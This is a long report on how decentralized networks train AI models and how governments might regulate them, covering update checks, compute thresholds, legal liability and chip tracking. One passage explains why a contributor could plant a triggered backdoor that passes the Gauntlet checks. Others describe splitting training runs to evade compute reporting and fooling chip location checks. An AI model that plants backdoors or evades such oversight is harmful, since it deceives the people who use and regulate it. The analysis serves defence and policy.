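median = (1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 1.05

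One participant has moved the average to eleven times its proper value but hardly moved the median. A trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight, also gives 1.05.

The median does not protect against an attacker who controls enough identities. If the attacker controls five of the ten and sends 101 from each, the median is halfway between the largest honest value and 101. With six, it is 101. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for one person to pose as several.

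Networks that run trained models face the same problem with the people who check the answers. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a random sample of evaluators score each answer from 0 to 10. Dishonest evaluators might raise their friends' scores, lower their competitors', add random noise, or cheat only occasionally. In simulations based on real scores, the median and trimmed mean resisted these attacks better than the plain average. But honest evaluators were sometimes unreliable too, and on some tasks they tended to give higher scores to worse answers, which a median can't correct when most evaluators make the same mistake.

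Tian and colleagues, who work for the company DGrid AI, also adjust how much each evaluator counts. If d is an evaluator's distance from the agreed score, divided by 10, the system multiplies the evaluator's weight by:

1 + λ(0.5 − d)

Here λ sets how quickly weights change. An evaluator's weight rises whenever their score is within five points of the agreed score, which is very lenient on a ten-point scale. An evaluator who always gave friends three extra points would still gain weight, though more slowly than an honest one. The system also caps weights, so over time both evaluators could reach the cap and count equally.

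### How Gauntlet checks training work

Gauntlet, the system behind Covenant-72B, tests whether an update actually improves the model. Lidin and colleagues describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. Each participant receives a portion of the training data, trains on it, and uploads an update.
2. A validator runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether the participant is active and was working from the current version of the model.
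3. For some participants, the validator measures the model's error on a small batch of text, applies the update, and measures the error again. The improvement becomes the participant's "LossScore".
4. The validator compares the improvement on the participant's own data with the improvement on other data. If the update helps more with the other data, the participant gets a negative score.
5. The validator combines these results with a ranking it keeps from earlier rounds and selects up to 20 updates.
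6. The system rescales the selected updates according to their median size before averaging them.

The comparison in step 4 helps catch copying. Someone who trained on a set of texts should improve the model most on those texts. A copied update has no connection to the copier's own portion, so it would fail the comparison about half the time if both sets of text were equally difficult. One round is too unreliable to show that someone copied, but the ranking accumulates evidence over multiple rounds.

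The test also makes fake identities harder to exploit. One person can register as three participants, but each needs a separate update trained on different data, and a single server has only 20 minutes per round to produce them. Someone cheating the payment system this way would still have to do most of the work properly.

Rescaling limits the damage from an extreme update. In the example above, suppose the tenth participant sent −101. A plain average would be −9.2, which would push the parameter in the wrong direction. If the system first reduced the bad update to the median size of 1.05, the average would be about 0.8 instead of 1.0, so the parameter would still move in the right direction, but by a little less.

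In a typical round, the system left out about seven updates. Some failed the checks and some were of low quality, but others may have been excluded only because there were already 20 contributors, so the figure doesn't show how many people tried to cheat.

Gauntlet would be much less likely to catch a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a particular phrase. An update containing one could improve the model on ordinary text and pass every test above, since a small random batch is very unlikely to include the phrase. Tian and colleagues cite federated learning research in which a few participants planted backdoors in a shared model. Nobody appears to have shown that this happened to Covenant-72B, but a good LossScore wouldn't rule it out.

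A determined attacker could also afford to run many contributing servers. Nine servers at $50 an hour each would cost about $10,800 a day. If the validator selected all nine, they would be a majority of the 17 or so contributors in a typical round. To be selected, they would have to submit updates that looked useful, but this would not be very hard for an attacker who wants to hide a behaviour in the model without making it worse at everything else.

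The validator can also abuse its position, since it chooses whose updates count. A dishonest validator could favour its friends or accept a bad update. Other people could repeat its measurements if they had the same updates and test data, but someone would have to do that work.

Checking the quality of work doesn't stop a machine's owner from reading other people's data, because the machine can return perfect answers while the owner copies every prompt. Secure aggregation can reduce what participants learn from one another's updates. But if a method reveals only the combined update, the network can't score each person's contribution as Gauntlet does. A group of hospitals may therefore have to give up some checking to protect its patients, whereas a network that trains on public web text can check everything.

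### How many people it takes

The table compares how many people must behave badly for each kind of abuse to succeed. The Bittensor entries describe its rules in mid-2026, except the entry on scores, which uses Lui and Sun's older data.

| Abuse | Who has to take part | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off or overcharging a cloud customer | The management of one company | Courts, regulators and competitors |
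| Changing Bittensor's rules or pausing its chain | Two of three key holders | Participants can leave |
| Reducing a subnet's income by selling tokens | One large holder | The holder may sell at a loss |
| Fixing the scores in a subnet | Holders of most of the stake, often under 1 per cent of wallets | Other holders can move their stakes elsewhere |
| Ruining a plain average | One contributor | None, unless the network checks updates |
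| Ruining a median | About half of the identities | The cost of obtaining that many |
| Planting a backdoor despite Gauntlet | Perhaps one contributor, more probably several | Later updates may weaken it, or testers may find it |
| Reading a customer's data on a rented gaming card | The owner of that machine | The owner's honesty |

Decentralisation protects most clearly against abuse that requires many contributors to cooperate, provided they are really independent, and least against abuse that needs only one machine. A customer who sends private data to a hundred machine owners has to trust all of them, whereas a cloud customer has to trust one company and its staff.

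The table counts keys, wallets and identities, so it may overstate the number of people involved. Two key holders can have the same employer, and one investor can own twenty wallets. For a cloud company, the table may understate the number, because one management decision may need many employees to carry it out, and any of them could object or tell a journalist.

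## Which rules apply and who is responsible

The main AI laws in the EU and California apply once a model's total training compute passes a threshold, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. Spreading a training run across machines with many owners can make it harder to detect, but it doesn't remove the legal duty. Splitting the work is more useful for avoiding rules that apply to a single data centre or cloud customer. The law is least clear about who must comply when no company developed the model.

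### What each rule attaches to

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

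California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It applies to a "frontier developer", the person who trained the model or initiated the training. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

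If fifty participants each contribute 4 × 10²³ FLOP to one model, the total is 2 × 10²⁵, which puts the model above the EU threshold even though each participant does only 2 per cent of the work. The cluster rule in the 2023 US executive order, however, covered only chips in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Dividing those chips between two buildings might therefore have removed the owner's duty to report them.

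| Rule | What it attaches to | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Does splitting the work avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model, through its provider | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | The model, through its developer | 10²⁶ FLOP in total, plus a revenue test for the heaviest duties | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model, through its developer | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
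| 2023 US executive order | The model and the cluster | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s in one data centre | Revoked | No for the model, yes for the cluster |
| US proposal of January 2024 | The cloud provider's foreign customer | None for identity checks | Apparently never finalised | Not the identity check |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Data centres serving companies from China and other restricted countries | About 750 H100 chips | In force | Not across linked sites |
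| Remote Access Security Act | Foreigners' use of controlled chips over a network | None in the bill | Passed by the House only | Depends on later regulations |

Enforcing a model threshold requires knowing the total compute used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU Act nor the 2023 order provided an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer reports. An open training run is easier to check than a company's because its figures are public.

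Open networks currently fall outside the strictest rules because none has come near these thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and a 200th of California's 10²⁶. If the largest decentralised runs keep growing about fivefold a year, one would pass the EU threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029.

### Checks on cloud customers

American law has no general requirement for cloud providers to find out who is training a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed one for foreign customers. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Some respondents to an earlier consultation predicted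 that capable hackers would get round identity checks.

The proposal relied on two executive orders. The January 2021 order concerned identity checks, and the October 2023 order, since revoked, was the basis for the reports on AI training and the checks by resellers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the proposal as not finalised. The entry is based on a copy from March 2025, but no final rule seems to have followed.

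Customer checks have instead come through export controls. The US bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent such chips in other countries. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asian data centres. American authorities are investigating the company for possible export control breaches.

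A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

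The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units, and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 34 per cent utilisation, that many chips could train Covenant-72B in a little over three weeks and would take about 15 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

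Suppliers must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries who trains a model for a company inside one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. A data centre that was already serving such companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can become subject to the rule if their use changes.

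The rule may not last in its present form. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and its legal authority could be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The department had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

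The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled chip over a network if the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It also covers people who provide such access. In principle, the department could therefore apply it to an American who lets a decentralised network use a server, though the bill leaves such details to later regulations.

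The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence legislation. That act also has provisions against remote access by Chinese companies, but Congress still had to pass the whole package.

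### Compute structuring

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough compute to trigger a check or a report. The banking equivalent is a crime in the United States, where banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. Someone who makes two deposits of $6,000 to avoid the report is guilty of "structuring", even if they earned the money honestly.

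Compute rules lack some features of banking law. Banks must add up the cash that a customer deposits in one day, and American law protects banks that share suspicions of money laundering with one another. Splitting deposits to avoid reporting is also an offence in itself, whereas a developer who splits a training run breaks the law under the EU and Californian thresholds only by failing to meet the obligations that apply to the total compute.

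One response is to count linked workloads together. The November 2026 rule does this for "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten advises companies to keep a running total for each group of customers across all linked sites. This should work well when one operator owns the sites. It is less clear whether the definition covers unrelated providers whose machines are linked only by the customer.

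Providers would need to compare records to catch that. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a provider could look at how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses. But a provider that sees only its own end of the connection will struggle to tell what is at the other end. The paper says work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly to deal with the problem. Heim and Pilz, the researchers quoted by Transformer, propose a government programme for sharing information between providers.

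Such a programme would have to cover many more ordinary customers. If a developer divides a run equally among ten providers, for example, reporting has to start at a tenth of the threshold to catch it. Providers compete with one another and may not want to reveal their largest customers, and foreign providers may not take part. A central body could reduce the first two problems by collecting only names and chip-hours, which would let it add up the totals without learning much else.

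Adding up usage by customer would not work for a network like Covenant-72B, because its participants really were different customers. Nobody was hiding the size of the run, so this was not structuring in the banking sense. The difficult case is a private group that uses many separate accounts and announces nothing.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Rahman (2026) warns that developers may arrange their hardware to evade registration and monitoring. Rahman recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

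### Ball's case against thresholds

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks that thresholds would lose their value even if nobody evaded them. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* sets out his argument, written after the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. It goes roughly like this:

1. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, including small ones.
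2. Legislators can raise the threshold, but developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Capabilities that once needed a very large model soon appear in models far below the threshold.
3. Some models improve when they spend longer reasoning about a question, and a threshold for training compute leaves this out.
4. Decentralised training lets a developer divide a run into pieces. A customer check with a compute threshold then shows evaders how small the pieces need to be.

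Ball's evidence for the second point is that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months. For the third, he says that SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, although the bill was meant for the next generation of frontier models.

He is more cautious about the fourth point. He does not expect the leading companies to hide their training runs, and he was not sure that developers could combine data centres with different owners. Developers have since done this at a small scale with Covenant-72B. He also predicted that the Commerce Department would finalise its customer checks, probably with a compute threshold. That proposal stalled, but the 2026 export rule has such a threshold and counts linked sites together, which partly addresses his objection.

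Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to pick out a few developers for closer examination, not measure danger. People can then test the models themselves. Ball accepts that thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the models that the largest companies will train over the next couple of years, but he objects to using them for lasting rules that impose real costs.

Legislators have also made thresholds more flexible. The European Commission can change the EU threshold and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. California's revenue test keeps small start-ups from falling under the heaviest duties as compute gets cheaper, which addresses much of Ball's first point. But the same test would also exempt an open network with little revenue, however capable its model.

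Heim and Pilz's reply, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier model, answers the fourth point fairly well but not the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, while the EU threshold stays the same. At that rate, a model at the frontier when a law passed would have only a 64th of the training compute of a frontier model three years later. Regulators then have to choose between covering many more models and ignoring capabilities that worried them three years earlier.

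Ball's second point is probably the hardest to answer, and it would apply even if every model came from a single data centre. Decentralised networks make it more important because they use amounts of compute that the leading companies have already exceeded.

### Who provides a model that strangers trained

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the provider, the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. In a training run like Covenant-72B, different people could fill each of these roles.

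The protocol's author is probably not the provider. The author wrote software that lets machines train models together, and publishing it doesn't by itself place the resulting models on the market.

A node owner's position is similar to that of a cloud company renting out chips, which does not become the provider of its customers' models. Node owners do some of the training, so they arguably help to develop the model, but they don't choose the data or the design, and they don't release anything under their own name.

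The organiser best fits the definition of a provider. Someone who decides what to train and arranges for others to do the work is having a model developed. If they also release it under their own name, they are the provider, even if they own none of the machines.

The publisher of a model's weights may not be its provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's online repository is the provider. A person who merely copies a published model has not developed it. Someone who modifies it heavily can become the provider of the new version, and the guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses a third of the original training compute.

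Responsibility for the real Covenant-72B is fairly easy to assign, because Covenant AI organised the run and released the model. Under the guidelines, a model that produces text generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, as Covenant-72B's did. The duties are light because its training took far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model with a free and open-source licence, the main duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

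A run without an organiser would be much harder to classify. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the case. If participants chose the design by vote and the software published the weights automatically, there might be no coordinator, and the consortium might have no address or legal form. Volunteers could also argue that they never placed the model on the market, because the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Participants in a network that pays them would find this harder to argue.

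California's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who "initiated" the training, so it could cover an organiser who uses other people's machines. Node owners are unlikely to qualify, because none of them would use anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The Ooki DAO judgment

Courts have already ruled on networks that seem to have nobody in charge. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. Its software let people make leveraged trades on cryptocurrency prices. The company bZeroX built the software and ran it until 2021, when it transferred control to the token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the US, saw this as an attempt to escape enforcement.

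The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. The group had no office, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. The judge later told the CFTC to serve the company's two founders as well, because they held tokens. Nobody appeared in court to defend the group, so in June 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment. The judgment treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered it to take down its website.

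The case shows that a group can be a defendant without registering as a company or having a director. No defendant challenged the CFTC's arguments, so the case is weaker evidence than a contested one, and other courts don't have to follow it. The judgment also did not settle whether each token holder who voted was personally liable for the fine.

A training network whose members vote on the data or on when to release the model would be rather like Ooki DAO. The comparison is weaker if owners only run the software and have no vote, because it is then less clear that they form an association.

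### The Tornado Cash ruling

Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes different people's cryptocurrency, which makes payments hard to trace. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

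The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The programs at issue were "immutable", meaning nobody could change them, remove them or stop others from using them. The court reasoned that something nobody can control is not property, so the Treasury could not block it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

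The ruling shows that a law written for owners and their property may not apply to software that has no owner. The court was interpreting only one statute, which Congress can amend, so such software is not beyond the law altogether. The people involved can also still be prosecuted. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

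The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied partly on the same statute, but it would have put duties on American cloud companies, which have owners and property. The ruling would also do little to help a network like Bittensor, because two key holders can change its software. Published weights fit the ruling better, since nobody can alter or recall every copy, although each copy has to run on a machine that somebody owns.

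## Controls that follow the chips

A government that can't rely on watching a few large sites can still follow the chips. They come from a small number of factories and often change hands several times before anyone trains a model on them. Export controls and inspections already exist, and NVIDIA tracks the location of some of its chips. Controls like these could make a secret frontier training run hard to organise, even if it were spread across many sites. They are much less useful against models small enough for ordinary hardware.

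*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 controls by how close they are to working. A control rated "Near-term" needs engineering but no basic research, while one rated "Requires R&D" looks plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so they are only a rough guide.

| Control | Rating | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Currently deployable | In force |
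| Chip registry | Near-term | Apparently none for all advanced chips |
| Location checks | Near-term, if done in software | NVIDIA requires them of some customers; a US bill is close to passing |
| Licences that expire | Requires R&D | Designs only |
| Whistleblower rewards | Not rated | The US Senate has passed a bill |
| On-site inspections | Currently deployable | US export officials carry out some |

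### Export controls and chip registries

Export controls apply when a company ships a chip abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and similar limits apply to the lithography machines needed to make them. Eastland reports that the H200 is the most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese customers have been allowed to buy, and that NVIDIA has stopped selling it in China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

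Smugglers get round these controls. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 per H100, $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips. Running at 34 per cent utilisation for 90 days, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold.

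Export controls also do not restrict buyers in countries where the chips are sold freely. A company in Texas or Germany can buy a server with eight B200s and join an open training run. The controls therefore limit which countries can host large amounts of compute, but not how people in those countries combine their machines. Kryś and colleagues still expect the controls to matter, because the new training methods change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need.

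A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. If complete, it would list the owner of every server with advanced chips, including those at small sites that satellite images and electricity records miss.

A chip registry would be easier to start properly because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, a class that includes all the leading AI chips. The registry wouldn't show what the chips were doing or who was renting them, and inspectors would also have to check that its entries were true. Nuclear inspectors can use radiation detectors at borders, but smuggled chips can't be detected this way.

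### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. If t is the time between sending and receiving, and c is the speed of light:

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply comes back after 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Optical fibre carries signals at two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to 100 kilometres, but a careful regulator would use 150 because a radio link is faster than fibre.

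An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer, because the answer can't travel faster than light. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. A slower answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. The main way to cheat would be to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a computer near the landmark.

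The survey cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does something similar. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's server sends readings to a service run by NVIDIA. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses communication delays to assess location.

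On 30 November, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA hasn't said what happens to a company that refuses. The tool can't identify who is using a chip remotely, so every chip in a decentralised network could pass the check.

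The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not require location technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), although its supporters described it as a location-checking bill. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

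By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. NVIDIA and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But NVIDIA privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it was technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

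### Licences that expire

A licence built into the chip would give a regulator some control after the sale. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, the chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. If the owner doesn't get a new, cryptographically signed licence before the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

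Renewable chip licences are the most direct answer to the worry that a decentralised network has no off switch, because they would work whoever owned the machine. But the regulator would need to know which chips to stop, and participants in a network don't publish their chips' serial numbers. In an emergency the regulator could refuse to renew any licences, but that would also stop every other job on the licensed chips.

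No chip has such a system yet. The survey cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the system. If work began now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and the end of 2034. The survey also expresses doubt that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against someone who can physically tamper with the chip.

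A simpler proposal is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside an approved group, for example to 1 gigabyte per second. This would make it harder to assemble a conventional cluster from separate groups, but would hardly affect decentralised training. A Covenant-72B participant sent an update of about 2 gigabytes after every 20 minutes of training, and sending it at the limit would take about two seconds. A 60 Mbps home connection is already more than 100 times slower than the limit.

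### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Rewards for whistleblowers need no new technology. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines to people who report illegal chip exports. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not punish whistleblowers. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House had apparently not voted on it by early December.

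The reward covers only export violations, so it wouldn't help someone who knew about an illegal training run on legally bought chips. A second bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation for reporting public dangers. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Many contributors to an open network have no employer, and some may not know enough about a training run to report anything.

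Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the serial numbers with a registry. They only need to check a sample. If a tenth of a company's registered chips are missing, a random sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. Sampling works well for a company with thousands of chips in one building. Visiting thousands of private homes would take far more staff, and probably warrants.

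Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how rival states could combine such methods. A state would have to show that its declared uses of compute follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones, which includes showing that nobody is hiding data centres or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify both on its own. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

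According to the paper, people will probably be able to get round the technical layers until much more research has been done. The other three layers are nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials.

Cheats will target the weakest part of the system, which for decentralised computing is probably the search for undeclared chips. This is because taps and sensors can only measure chips that inspectors have already found. The proposals also cover only workloads that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, whereas Covenant-72B used about 160 at a time.

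### Why a dispersed run is hard to keep secret

Decentralised training is less efficient, so a network needs more chips than a data centre to produce an equally good model. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training across 10,000 nodes is six times less efficient, which would raise the number to about 230,000 chips. These would draw around 280 megawatts in total. Renting them at $1.25 an hour each would cost about $600 million, compared with $100 million for the 38,000 chips.

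Someone has to buy or rent all these chips, and somebody has to look after each node. If n people know about a run, and each has an independent chance p of reporting it:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, a group of 20 has a 2 per cent chance of being reported, while a group of 10,000 is almost certain to be. The formula assumes that participants know what they are taking part in and don't all share the same loyalty or fear. Even so, keeping 10,000 people quiet for three months seems much harder than hiding their electricity use.

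Someone hiding a large run would therefore probably choose a few medium-sized sites over thousands of small ones. The measured penalty for eight nodes is about 1.5, so eight sites would need about 57,000 chips, or about 7,000 each. Each site would draw about 9 megawatts, much less than the largest data centres, and could have a small, trusted staff. A registry would be especially useful here, because few buyers need 7,000 advanced chips.

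None of this makes smaller runs easier to notice. A private group could repeat Covenant-72B with about twenty rented servers and very few people.

### Which chips the controls miss

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and their manufacturers did not build in licences of this kind. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, which is only about 2 per cent of the total even if each is as powerful as three H100s. New rules would gradually cover more of the stock as old chips fail or become too slow to be worth their electricity, but this would take years.

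Most of these proposals do not cover consumer graphics cards. Kryś and colleagues calculate that some 280,000 of these GPUs supplied about 94 per cent of Folding@home's computing power at its peak. A government could extend a registry to these cards, but it would have to track millions of private buyers and second-hand sales.

Networks that accept mixed hardware are difficult to control through any one type of chip. Suppose 70 per cent of a network's computing power comes from chips with expiring licences, and a regulator stops all of those chips. If the network is built to cope with losses, it continues at about 30 per cent of its previous speed, and its members can look for replacements.

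A state that objects to the controls can turn inspectors away, protect its own companies and try to make its own chips. It may also have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits. The survey notes that altering thousands of chips one at a time is impractical even for a state, and suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that prevents it. Such signs help only if inspectors can examine the chips afterwards. A backdoor added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect a whole production run.

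### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. According to the survey, he argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". In his view, a government that wanted to govern it in general would have to control all the computers and networks that people can link together, which he considers unrealistic at best. The reasoning appears to go like this:

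1. AI runs on processors, networks and software of the kinds people use for everything else.
2. People can combine these ordinary parts to train or run a model.
3. To control AI, a government would therefore have to control all of them.
4. No government can realistically do that.

The survey calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Whether it is right depends on how large a workload the government wants to control. An office computer and an H100 are both computers, but nobody can train a frontier model on the computers in an office. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced chips, using machines from ASML. A government that cares only about the largest runs can track several million chips from a few factories and ignore billions of other devices.

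Mueller's objection starts to apply at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the most that Folding@home could have done in 100 days. For runs well above this size, ordinary computers aren't yet a realistic substitute for advanced chips, so the third step doesn't follow. The objection is much stronger for a run the size of Covenant-72B, and it is hard to answer at all for a small finished model, which runs on a gaming card.

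The objection will also grow stronger, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. The survey's sources disagree about how far behind China is. The survey suggests that the concentration of chip production could stop being useful to regulators by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one. Expiring licences might not be widespread until 2032 to 2034, which could be too late for anyone to insist on them.

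### What the controls would cost

Chip tracking collects information about people who have done nothing wrong. Location records show where companies keep their machines, which competitors and foreign spies would like to know. Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to NVIDIA, so customers also have to trust their supplier with that data.

Expiring licences carry a larger security risk. Anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and anyone who disabled the licensing service could eventually stop the chips that depend on it, including those used by hospitals and banks. A government could also abuse the power to stop chips by using it against critics or foreign rivals. Countries that import chips have good reason to object, since the United States would have most of the control.

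Some designs would require several governments to approve each decision, and Baker and colleagues recommend something similar for any verification tool that can also enforce rules. Joint approval makes abuse harder, but it slows emergency responses and, if approval must be unanimous, lets a single government block them.

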